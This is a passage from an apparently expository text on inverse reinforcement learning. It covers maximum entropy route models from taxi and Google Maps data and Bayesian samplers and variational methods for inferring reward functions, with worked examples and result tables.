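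|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Z | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The average number of turns is 1.7. A driver who took Y on 30% of trips and Z on 70% would also average 1.7, as would one who took Y on 77% and X on 23%. Each of these distributions gives one route zero probability, which an average of 1.7 doesn't justify.

Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where ζ is a route. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so this distribution makes some routes more probable than others only as much as the observed averages require. If the observer counts only turns, the distribution gives route Y a probability of 55%, Z 33% and X 12%.

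To find it in general, write f̃ for the observed average features. Attach a multiplier θ to the requirement that the features match and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + μ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + μ = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ′))

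This is the softmax rule with routes as the options, and the multipliers are the preference parameters. But the derivation starts from what the observer knows, so it doesn't show that drivers choose this way.

### The same answer from maximum likelihood

An observer who assumes this distribution from the start can estimate θ by maximum likelihood. The average log-likelihood per trip is

θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

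and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

This is the tenant's model with routes in place of flats, so the log-likelihood is again concave. Its gradient is zero exactly when the observed features match the expected ones. The maximum likelihood estimate and the maximum entropy multipliers are therefore the same θ.

Now suppose the observer of the ten trips counts minutes as well as turns. The observed averages are 11.8 minutes and 1.7 turns. At θ = (0, 0) all three routes are equally probable, so the expected values are 12 minutes and 2.33 turns, and the gradient is (−0.2, −0.63). A step of half the gradient moves θ to (−0.1, −0.32), which changes the probabilities as follows:

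| Route | Before the step | After one step | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33% | 23% | 20% |
| Y | 33% | 48% | 70% |
| Z | 33% | 29% | 10% |

The expected number of turns falls to 1.97, closer to the observed 1.7. The expected time rises to 12.12 minutes, further from the observed 11.8, because the step lowered X's probability because of its turns, and X is also the fastest route. Later steps correct this. The likelihood is highest at θ = (−0.57, −0.80), so this driver would accept about 1.4 extra minutes to avoid a turn. The fit is perfect only because two parameters can match any probabilities for three routes.

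A city has too many routes to consider one by one. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the origin to find how often a driver would use each road segment. Multiplying each segment's frequency by its features and adding up the results gives the expected features of a route. To save time, they considered only reasonably good routes.

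### Three equal routes and a shared first turn

Earlier models applied the softmax rule at each junction to the ordinary Q-value of each turn, which is the reward of the best route after that turn. Ziebart and colleagues showed that this can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three routes from A to B have the same reward. Routes 1 and 2 begin with the same turn and separate later, while route 3 begins with a different turn.

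At the first junction, the best route after either turn is equally good, so the junction model gives each turn probability 1/2. Routes 1 and 2 begin with the same turn, so they get 1/4 each, and route 3 gets 1/2. The path model gives each route 1/3. On the return trip, the junction model also gives each route 1/3 if all three leave B by separate roads, although the routes are the same.

The mistake can also distort the estimate of θ. If a third of drivers take each route, two thirds make the turn towards routes 1 and 2. An observer using the junction model would conclude that the routes beyond that turn are better by log 2, or 0.69. At 0.57 per minute, that equals a saving of 1.2 minutes, which the drivers don't get.

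Soft Q-values remove the discrepancy. If each route is worth v, the turn towards routes 1 and 2 has a soft value of log(2eᵛ) = v + 0.69, and the other turn is worth v. The probabilities of the turns are then 2/3 and 1/3, and each route gets 1/3. This works on any road network where turns have certain results, because the softmax probability of a turn from s to s′ is

exp(r + V(s′) − V(s))

Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every V except the one at the origin, which is log Z. The result is exp(θ · f) / Z, the same as in the path model. The older models were biased because they ignored how many good routes lay beyond a turn. Ziebart and colleagues attributed the bias to normalising at each junction, but the model with soft Q-values also normalises there without producing the bias.

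*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) explains that transport researchers use the same recursion and call it recursive logit. The paper also warns that routes that share roads are not independent alternatives. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by one side street, half the drivers may well take route 3, just as half the people kept choosing the pony when a second bicycle was on offer. The junction model's 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would then be closer to the truth. Some versions of recursive logit account for such similarity.

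### How well the taxi model predicted

Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with three others on the withheld trips. The time-based model always predicts the fastest route, based on each road's speed. The margin-based model chooses weights that make the drivers' routes better than all alternatives by a margin, so it performs poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The researchers tested the junction model, the one with ordinary Q-values, using both its most probable route and the best route under its estimated weights.

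| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Margin-based | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Junctions, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Junctions, best route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The path model did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The path model gave a typical route about 2.9 times the probability that the junction model did, although their text and table are inconsistent about whether this measure used the training trips or the withheld ones.

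Most of the improvement came from estimating preferences at all. The path model closely matched 9.9 percentage points more of the trips than the time-based model, but only 2.2 points more than the best version of the junction model.

The model can also infer an unknown destination, as the observer in the maze did. After a driver has gone from A to B, the probability of each destination is proportional to

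prior × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

where each Z adds up exp(reward) over the routes between two places. A destination becomes more probable if the drive so far has brought the driver closer to it than to the others. In one example with five possible destinations, a cab heading west made the three eastern ones very improbable, and the choice between the other two depended mainly on the prior. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used similar data to predict drivers' next turns as well as their routes and destinations.

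### When the result of a turn is uncertain

So far, a turn has always led to the road the driver expected. Suppose instead that a driver chooses between a safe road worth −2 and a risky one that is worth 0 if clear and −4 if jammed, each with probability 1/2. Both roads are worth −2 on average.

For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied each path's exp(reward) by the probability of its chance events. This gives the risky road a value of log(½e⁰ + ½e⁻⁴) = −0.68, so the model predicts the driver will take it 79% of the time. If the jam's reward were −400 instead of −4, the prediction would still be 79%, because the clear outcome alone contributes log ½ = −0.69. The model treats the driver as partly able to choose whether there is a jam. They presented the formula as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour.

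Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proposed a better solution in 2010, called maximum causal entropy. A driver choosing a road doesn't yet know whether it is jammed, so the probability of each action may depend only on what has happened so far. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of the actions and leaves out the randomness of the traffic:

H(π) = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π is the policy. Maximising causal entropy while matching the expected features gives the softmax rule with soft Q-values, in which the value of an action includes the average of V over the possible next states. Both roads then have a value of −2, so the driver takes each half the time. If each action has only one possible result and the starting point is fixed, causal entropy (with γ = 1) equals the entropy of the paths, so the earlier derivation still holds.

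Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) proved in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that maximising causal entropy is equivalent to maximising the likelihood when rewards are linear in θ. In their proof, the likelihood is an average over all the behaviour the person might show, so the equivalence can fail when the record is limited and transitions are random.

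### Luck in a limited record

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare maximum likelihood with a method called min-max inverse reinforcement learning. The min-max method chooses the θ that minimises

V(start) − θ · f̃

This is the best total the person could expect under θ, including the entropy bonus, minus the reward their recorded trips earned. The estimate is therefore the θ that makes the record look least like a mistake. V(start) is a maximum over policies of expressions linear in θ, so the whole expression is convex and has no false minima. For a single trip, the two methods are related by

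−log likelihood = V(start) − θ · f + luck

luck = Σ [ V(sₜ₊₁) − average of V over the states that could have followed ]

Luck also includes how good the starting state is compared with the average start. When transitions are certain and every trip starts in the same state, luck is zero, so both methods give the same estimate. The two estimates also agree with unlimited data, because good and bad luck average out.

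Luck can make the likelihood harder to maximise. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a person starts in state x. Action a leads to y for certain, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. A second choice then earns θx in x, or θy in y, if the person takes a, and nothing if they take b. The record is a single trip in which the person took b, ended up in y and took a. The table gives its likelihood at two values of θ and at the point halfway between them:

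| θx | θy | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.19 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.23 |

The likelihood is lowest in the middle, so it isn't concave. When transitions are certain, the later values of V cancel in the log-likelihood. Here the person could have ended up in x but didn't, so half of V(x) remains, with the wrong sign for concavity. For larger problems of this kind, nobody knows whether the maximum can be found reliably in a reasonable time.

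The min-max method avoids this problem, but luck makes its estimates noisier. If a driver happened to spend more time in jams than the model predicts, the method would underestimate how much the driver minds jams. Maximum likelihood avoids this error because it evaluates each action given the situation the driver was in. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to be more precise when transitions are random, but leave open whether any practical method can be both precise and easy to compute.

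### How many trips are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the squared error of the min-max estimate shrinks in proportion to d/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of independent trips, d is the number of features, and rewards are linear in θ. The result holds with high probability once n is large enough, provided that the model is correct and transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, d may have to be replaced with a larger number, but the squared error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

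They also prove a lower bound on the error. Even if the observer already knows θ to within a small neighbourhood, for any method there is some θ in that neighbourhood for which the squared error is at least a constant times d/n, with probability at least 1/2. When transitions are certain, therefore, no other method can improve on the min-max rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

A squared error proportional to 1/n means a typical error proportional to 1/√n, as in the tenant example. The theory used there described only the limit of large n, whereas the new result gives an explicit number of trips after which the bound applies. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning were weaker. They limited the excess loss, which is how much worse the estimate fits than the best θ, and they shrank in proportion to 1/√n and grew with the square of a trip's length. Reducing such a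 bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many trips, while the new bound needs ten times as many. Earlier guarantees for θ itself also required the records to cover all the states well.

The large-sample formula d/2n suggests that estimating 22 parameters from the taxi study's 1,850 trips lowers the average log probability of a new trip by about 0.006. The formula assumes the trips are independent, which is optimistic because only 25 drivers made them. Even so, 0.006 is tiny compared with the 1.06 difference between the path and junction models, so with this many trips, choosing a better model mattered far more than collecting more data would have.

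The guarantee in Zeng and colleagues' 2022 paper concerns the number of computing steps, not the number of trips. The same is true of their later guarantee for problems such as Zurcher's. Running the program longer on the same 1,850 trips can't make up for a shortage of data.

### What the Hessian norm leaves out

The d/n rate measures error in what mathematicians call the Hessian norm:

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*)

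H is the Hessian of the min-max loss at θ*, the best-fitting θ. When transitions are deterministic, H is the covariance matrix of the route features, as it was for the tenant's flats. An error in θ counts heavily if it changes the predicted routes a lot, and not at all if it leaves them unchanged.

The taxi features include an error of the second sort. Each road segment has one road type and one speed level, so the miles by road type and the miles by speed each add up to the length of the route. If the observer adds 1 to every weight on road type and subtracts 1 from every weight on speed, the reward of every route stays the same. The observer therefore can't tell from the trips how much of a preference for fast main roads is due to speed and how much to road type. The main theorem rules out such cases by assuming that H is positive definite, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain how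 to extend it by ignoring the directions in which H is zero.

Errors can also be large where H is small but not zero. Suppose one combination of features has variance 1 across routes and another has variance 0.01. With 1,850 trips, the standard errors of their weights are about 0.02 and 0.23, but each adds the same 1/1,850 to the expected squared error in the Hessian norm. The second weight hardly affects predictions on today's roads, but it could matter a great deal on a new road with an unusual combination of features.

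### The same method in Google Maps

Fifteen years after the taxi study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied these methods to roads around the world. It used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, including a separate weight for every connection in the road network. To make the computation possible, it divided the world into regions and estimated each region's parameters separately.

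They measure route quality by the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. They report relative increases in this share of about 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers such as scooters. For driving worldwide, the share was 49.6%, compared with 42.8% for a system that chose the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns. The two-wheeler figure comes from nine test cities.

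The next table compares exact matches in those nine cities. The last three models all use the most flexible reward function.

| Model | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Junctions, ordinary Q-values | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Whole paths | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Mixed | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The mixed model uses soft values for a limited number of steps ahead and assumes that the person follows the best route after that. Barnes and colleagues found that ten steps worked best, and suggest that people may consider many routes nearby but simplify farther ahead. The evidence for this is weak, because the mixed model beat the next-best model by only about 0.2 percentage points, with p-values of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

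The path and junction models performed about equally well, with the junction model slightly better for two-wheelers. Using a richer reward function made more difference than the choice of model. With a simple weighted sum of road features, both models matched about 45% of driving trips, around five percentage points less than in the table. The bias in the three-route example hardly affected which route ranked best in these cities.

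The path model can also fail on large networks, because Z includes routes with loops. Suppose a driver at some junction can choose between two loops that return to it, each with reward −c. There are 2ᵏ ways to go round k times, each with weight e⁻ᶜᵏ, so the total weight over all k is finite only if c is more than log 2, or about 0.69. If c is smaller, longer and longer routes dominate and the model breaks down. Barnes and colleagues saw signs of this during training when rewards came close to zero, and managed it by choosing the starting values and step sizes carefully.

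### Why good predictions don't prove the preferences right

Abbeel and Ng showed that a policy matching the person's features earns the same reward as the person under every θ, so matching them doesn't show that the estimated θ is correct. Different weights can also predict the same routes, as with road type and speed.

Estimated weights can also reflect things other than preferences, such as mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road segment as private property because of a gate that never closes. Drivers kept using the road, so the model gave the segment a large positive weight, which cancelled the penalty for private property. In Spokane, the map showed a segment as drivable when posts blocked it, and the model gave it a large negative weight. Both weights improved the predictions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect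 people's true preferences.

The trips may also be misleading. Barnes and colleagues used trips that people made with navigation switched on, and some of those people were probably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. Their choices would then partly reflect how Google Maps already ranked routes.

A stricter test is whether the estimated reward function still works when the situation changes. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant-like robot whose true reward function they knew. They estimated a reward function from its behaviour, then used it to train a second robot with a disabled body. The second robot scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward. When trained on a reward function from IQ-Learn, a rival method, it scored −1, even though IQ-Learn had imitated a standard version of the robot fairly well.

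For people, the equivalent would be predicting how drivers respond to a new toll or a closed bridge. Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in transport research. They point out that a reward function can reproduce today's routes and still be wrong about such changes. For example, if someone corrected the map at the gate in Nottingham but kept the estimated weights, the penalty for private property would disappear but the bonus would remain, and the system could start sending drivers out of their way to use that road.

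## Simulated agents with unknown goals: a posterior over whole reward functions

The taxi study ended with a single weight for each road feature. Other weights might explain the same trips equally well but predict different routes once a bridge closes, and a single estimate leaves them out. A Bayesian observer can give every candidate a probability. Ramachandran and Amir developed this approach in 2007 for a very general case, in which each state has its own unknown reward. They tested the method on simulated agents, whose true rewards they knew.

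Their opening example has four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions. Every move has a fixed result except a₁ in s₁, which leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The agent takes a₁ everywhere. A high reward at s₁, s₂ or s₃ would explain why it keeps returning to s₁. Similarly, a man who goes to the same pub every night may like the pub, or he may hope to see one of two friends who sometimes come in.

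### The likelihood and its missing denominator

The unknown θ is now the whole list of rewards R(s), one for each of N states. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total discounted reward, isn't experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout. They use ordinary Q-values and write the posterior as

P(R | D) ∝ exp(β Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) × P(R)

where the sum runs over the observed actions. This leaves out the denominator of the softmax rule, Σ exp(β Q(sᵢ, a′; R)), which depends on R and so can't be treated as a constant.

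The omission makes the printed formula favour higher rewards whatever the agent did. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the observer adds 0.1 to the reward of every state. Every Q-value rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the agent's choices stay the same and the evidence shouldn't favour either version. But at β = 1 the formula multiplies the posterior by e for each observed action, or by about 22,000 after ten actions. Raising a reward never lowers a Q-value, so under a uniform prior the formula peaks where every reward is as high as the prior allows.

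The paper doesn't make clear whether the program also left out the denominator. Later work, including Choi and Kim's, restores it. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the exponential form an ad hoc choice and probably the method's weakest point.

### What each prior assumes

Ramachandran and Amir suggest five priors. The first four treat the rewards in different states as independent, and the table gives each prior's density for a reward r in one state. The fifth applies to all the states together.

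| Prior | Density, up to a constant | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 between −Rmax and Rmax | An observer who knows only the range |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Problems where most rewards are negligible |
| Laplace | exp(−∣r∣/2σ) | The same |
| Beta | 1/√(x(1 − x)), with x = r/Rmax | Planning problems with a few goal states |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)) | Problems where neighbouring states have related rewards |

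The Gaussian and Laplace priors have the same stated purpose but treat large rewards differently. The Laplace prior gives the same density to a reward of 4 in one state and 0 in three others as it does to a reward of 1 in all four. The Gaussian prior with σ = 1 gives the evenly spread rewards about 400 times the density of the single large one. The Laplace prior is therefore the better choice for an observer who expects one prize and nothing else.

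The Beta prior puts 41% of its probability in the lowest and highest tenths of the range, compared with 20% for a uniform prior. But it is symmetric, so it makes goals as likely as ordinary states. An observer who expects only a few goals needs an asymmetric Beta prior.

The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Its first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. J sets how strongly the rewards of neighbouring states are related, and H sets the general level of the rewards. As the formula is written, J has to be negative for neighbouring states to have similar rewards.

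Ramachandran and Amir also mention a flat prior with no limits on the rewards. This prior can't work with the softmax denominator, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. The posterior would then be constant along an infinite line, so its total would be infinite.

### Sampling without the normalising constant

Bayes' rule requires summing the likelihood times the prior over all reward functions. With 16 states and only ten possible rewards for each, there are 10¹⁶ reward functions, and the observer would have to solve the agent's planning problem for each one.

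Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this because it compares only two reward functions at a time, and the total cancels in their ratio. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward functions with spacing δ:

1. Pick a reward function R at random from the grid and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values that the current policy would have under the neighbour's rewards. With the policy fixed, these are linear in the rewards, so this only takes solving linear equations.
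4. Check whether any action now beats the one the policy takes. If so, update the policy, starting from the old one. The new policy usually differs only slightly, so a few rounds are enough.
5. Move to the neighbour or stay put by the usual Markov chain Monte Carlo rule, which needs only the ratio of the two posteriors.
6. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

The average of the recorded reward functions approximates the posterior mean. The softmax denominator would add little computation, because it is a sum over a few actions whose Q-values the program already has.

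### Does the sampler converge quickly?

Ramachandran and Amir prove that under a uniform prior PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε). The theorem requires Rmax, the largest allowed reward, to shrink in proportion to 1/N. It covers only how quickly the sampler approaches the posterior, so it would hold even if the posterior favoured the wrong reward function.

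A sampler can get stuck when the posterior has several high peaks, and the proof deals with this by limiting how high they can be. With n observed actions, the log posteriors of two reward functions under the printed formula can't differ by more than

B = 2βn Rmax / (1 − γ)

The proof takes n to be N and uses a lemma by David Applegate and Ravi Kannan, in which the bound on the number of steps grows with e^(2B). e^B is the largest ratio that the data could produce between two posterior densities, so the bound grows with the square of that ratio. If the data could make one reward function 1,000 times as probable as another, the bound goes up by a factor of a million.

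Making Rmax proportional to 1/N keeps B constant and the posterior within a fixed factor of the uniform prior. The posterior therefore can't concentrate on the true rewards, however large N becomes.

The posterior will often be much closer to uniform than B guarantees. Suppose there are 100 states, 100 observed actions, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 0.01. Two actions can then differ in value by at most 0.18, so an agent choosing between them takes the better one at most 54.5% of the time. Even if every choice were that informative, 100 of them would give average odds of only about 5 to 1 between two opposite preferences. The guarantee is still weak in this example, because B is 20 and e^(2B) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. With 1,000 states, 1,000 actions and Rmax = 0.001, the odds would be about 1.2 to 1.

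The scale of the rewards affects the inference, because the likelihood depends on β times the rewards. Shrinking the rewards a hundredfold at the same β amounts to assuming the agent is a hundred times less reliable. Ramachandran and Amir say that small rewards are not really a restriction, because the observer can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the best policy. This is true of the policy for a given reward function, but rescaling afterwards does not undo the effect on the likelihood.

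The person who took the better of two options 73 times out of 100 shows how much evidence this can lose. Suppose θ is the difference in value and β is 1. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1, the posterior mean is 0.82 and θ is almost certainly positive. With a prior from −0.01 to 0.01, the posterior mean is 0.0008, which is still only 0.08 after multiplying by 100, and the probability that θ is positive is 56%. The observer could keep the evidence by raising β to 100, but this would also restore B to its original size and remove the speed guarantee.

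When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried the PolicyWalk sampler, they found that the most important factor was its starting point, and that it improved only slightly on the reward function they started from. This suggests that the sampler had not converged, since a converged sampler no longer depends on where it started.

### Choosing one reward function or one policy

If an observer needs a single estimate of the reward function, the best one depends on the measure of error. Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the rewards, and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. They prefer both to the MAP estimate because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest.

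An observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf needs a policy that loses little value compared with the best one. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the rewards, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward function. The policy that is best for the mean reward function therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state. The observer can plan once with the mean instead of comparing policies under thousands of sampled reward functions.

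Ramachandran and Amir claim that this policy minimises the expected loss however one combines the losses from different starting states, but their argument only covers adding them. Suppose the agent may start in state A or state B, and the observer gives two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, probability ½ each. In state A, turning left loses 1 if R₁ is true, and turning right loses 1.1 if R₂ is true. In state B, turning left loses 1 if R₂ is true, and turning right loses 1.1 if R₁ is true. The loss is otherwise zero.

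| Policy | Losses under R₁ | Losses under R₂ | Average sum | Average root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in both places | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, then left | 0 and 0 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |

Turning left in both places is the best policy for the mean reward function and has the smaller average sum of the two losses. But if the observer instead combines the losses by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the other policy is better.

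Ramachandran and Amir also state, without giving a proof, that Ng and Russell's original algorithm gives the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the observer knows the agent's whole policy and that policy is optimal. Both methods penalize the total size of the rewards, since the log of the Laplace density is proportional to −∣r∣. But Ng and Russell's objective also rises in proportion to the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, while the printed likelihood contains only the value of the chosen action. With β and σ both 1 and each state observed once, that likelihood outweighs the penalty, and the MAP estimate is again the highest allowed reward everywhere. Restoring the denominator makes the likelihood depend on the gap, but with diminishing returns, unlike Ng and Russell's objective.

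Choi and Kim match another version of Ng and Russell's algorithm, which uses sampled trajectories, to MAP estimation with a uniform prior. Their likelihood for this version depends on how far the value of the agent's trajectories falls below the best possible value. Whether an older method is a MAP estimate, and under which prior, therefore depends on how the observer defines the likelihood.

### Is the mean worse than the peak?

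Choi and Kim argue for the MAP estimate with an example in which the posterior mean contradicts the observed behavior. Five states form a chain. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other sends it back to the leftmost state. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost, and 0 in the others. With γ = 0.9, the agent does best by always trying to move right. The observer sees it do so in every state and estimates the two end rewards, knowing that both lie between 0 and 1. In the leftmost state, the best policy under the posterior mean is to stay there, while the best policy under the MAP estimate is to try to move right, as the agent did.

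If the agent stays put whenever it can't move further, it does better by trying to leave the leftmost state only if the reward at the right end is at least 3.9 times the reward at the left. Only 13% of the possible pairs of rewards satisfy this. The data make those pairs more probable, but the other pairs still shift the average away from them.

The prior also gives the MAP estimate an advantage. Choi and Kim use normal priors with means equal to the true rewards, 0.1 and 1. Limiting the range to between 0 and 1 changes the prior means to 0.47 and 0.54 but leaves the peaks at the true values. However, the MAP estimate also implied the right policy under a uniform prior.

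Choi and Kim then compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean in simulated gridworlds, mazes made of squares. With the Gaussian prior that had generated the true weights, the MAP estimate was closer to those weights in all four comparisons, and its policies lost less value. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate was further from the true weights in all four comparisons, though its policies lost less value in three. These results don't support Choi and Kim's description of the MAP estimate as consistently better. The comparison also depends on the sampler, because an average taken before the draws have converged isn't the posterior mean.

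### The early simulations

Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They used two kinds of imperfect agent, one that learned by trial and error but was stopped before it reached the best policy, and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the softmax rule, so the likelihood was wrong for both. They report that PolicyWalk with a uniform prior estimated the rewards with substantially less error than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and that the resulting policy lost substantially less value.

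For a problem with 16 states, they also compared the sampled rewards with the reward functions that had led a simulated agent to take the same path. The two sets looked very similar when their rewards in two of the states were plotted. This comparison tests the spread of the posterior as well as its centre, but it covers only one small problem.

The Ising prior came from a test with adventure games in which the agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has a key or a door is locked, and states that differ in one such fact are neighbours. Neighbours often have similar rewards. Once the agent has the treasure, for example, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. The Ising prior gave smaller errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

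These experiments showed that the method could work with agents that make mistakes. The experiments had no human participants, and the main comparison was with one earlier algorithm.

### Unknown reliability and lasting shocks

PolicyWalk has to be given a value for β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead gave the agent's policy a prior that depends on the reward function. In their main version, the policy follows the softmax rule with an unknown β, which has a gamma prior with mean 1. The sampler proposes a reward function and a β together, so the posterior covers both. Behaviour alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, but here each reward lies between 0 and 1, which limits the scale.

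The tests used random decision problems and mazes, with 100 runs in each setting. When the observer acted for the agent by always taking the best action under the estimated rewards, it scored higher than the agent on the agent's own reward function. It could do this because it treated the agent's lapses as noise and didn't copy them. The tests suited the method, since the simulated agents followed the softmax rule that it assumes.

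At about the same time, economists were applying posterior sampling to problems like Harold Zurcher's. Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, merged the inner and outer loops. At each step of the sampler, their program slightly improves its estimate of the values, reusing results from earlier steps instead of solving the planning problem afresh for each θ. The computation required becomes comparable to that for a model without planning. They prove that under standard conditions the draws converge to the true posterior from any starting point.

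*Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables* (Norets, 2009) allows shocks to persist from month to month. If a bus has a hidden fault for months, the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions is a high-dimensional integral over every possible history of the fault. Norets's sampler treats the hidden shocks as further unknowns and draws them along with θ. This removes the need to assume that shocks are independent across months, an assumption Rust's tests had rejected for the newer buses.

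### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Going from rewards to Q-values requires solving a planning problem, but going back is easy. If the observer knows the Q-values, the reward of an action is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

ValueWalk, the sampler in Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper, therefore proposes Q-values. It uses them directly in the softmax likelihood and computes rewards from them with the equation above to evaluate the prior. Because the prior is over rewards rather than Q-values, ValueWalk also multiplies by a determinant that corrects for the change of variables. Leaving the determinant out made little difference in practice.

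These calculations are smooth enough for the program to find the slope of the log posterior and use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope to propose points that are far away but still probable. The table gives the seconds needed for each effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw. The middle row is PolicyWalk with the same slope-based proposals.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
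|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two samplers' draws in the nine-state problem, and the posteriors matched.

That problem also shows that a single estimate would miss how the possible rewards depend on each other. The agent starts in one corner of a 3-by-3 grid and walks to an exit worth 10, going around a square worth −30. After 50 observed steps, the posterior still allowed the exit to have a mildly negative reward, but only in combination with negative rewards elsewhere. The agent may be heading for something good, or it may be getting away from squares it dislikes. An observer who looked only at the exit's reward would see the uncertainty but not this dependence.

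ValueWalk also works when the state is a list of continuous measurements, as in a simulated moon landing, but training on such tasks took 2 to 19 hours.

### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference is faster. The observer picks a convenient family of distributions, such as the normal, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, took one to five minutes on the same tasks. But AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which largely determines the rewards, so its posterior is too narrow.

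QVIRL, the method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), also keeps a distribution over the Q-values. It uses a neural network to give each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation, and each pair of Q-values a correlation. The correlations are essential because the likelihood depends only on differences between Q-values, which can be known well even when the values themselves are not.

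The largest of several normally distributed Q-values isn't normally distributed. QVIRL approximates its distribution by a normal one with about the same mean and variance, using a method Charles Clark published in 1961. The rewards are then approximately normal too. A second approximation gives the average softmax probability of each action. The program adjusts the network to make the observed actions probable while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior, as measured by KL divergence.

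Bajgar and colleagues tested this on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares each. In each gridworld, the observer saw five walks of up to five steps. They used ValueWalk as the reference for the true posterior. In the last row, 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the best possible return.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
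| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Return of the best policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals contained the true reward only about half the time, and its policies did worse than random behaviour. QVIRL came close to the sampler on both measures. But the agents followed the softmax rule, and the observer knew β and used the rewards' true distribution as the prior. The 90% figure therefore shows that the approximation is accurate when the model is right, and an observer of real people couldn't count on the same accuracy.

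Another experiment tested how a wrong β affects QVIRL. Slightly underestimating the agent's reliability generally did less harm than overestimating it. With very few observed walks, assuming a less reliable agent even gave better results than using the true β.

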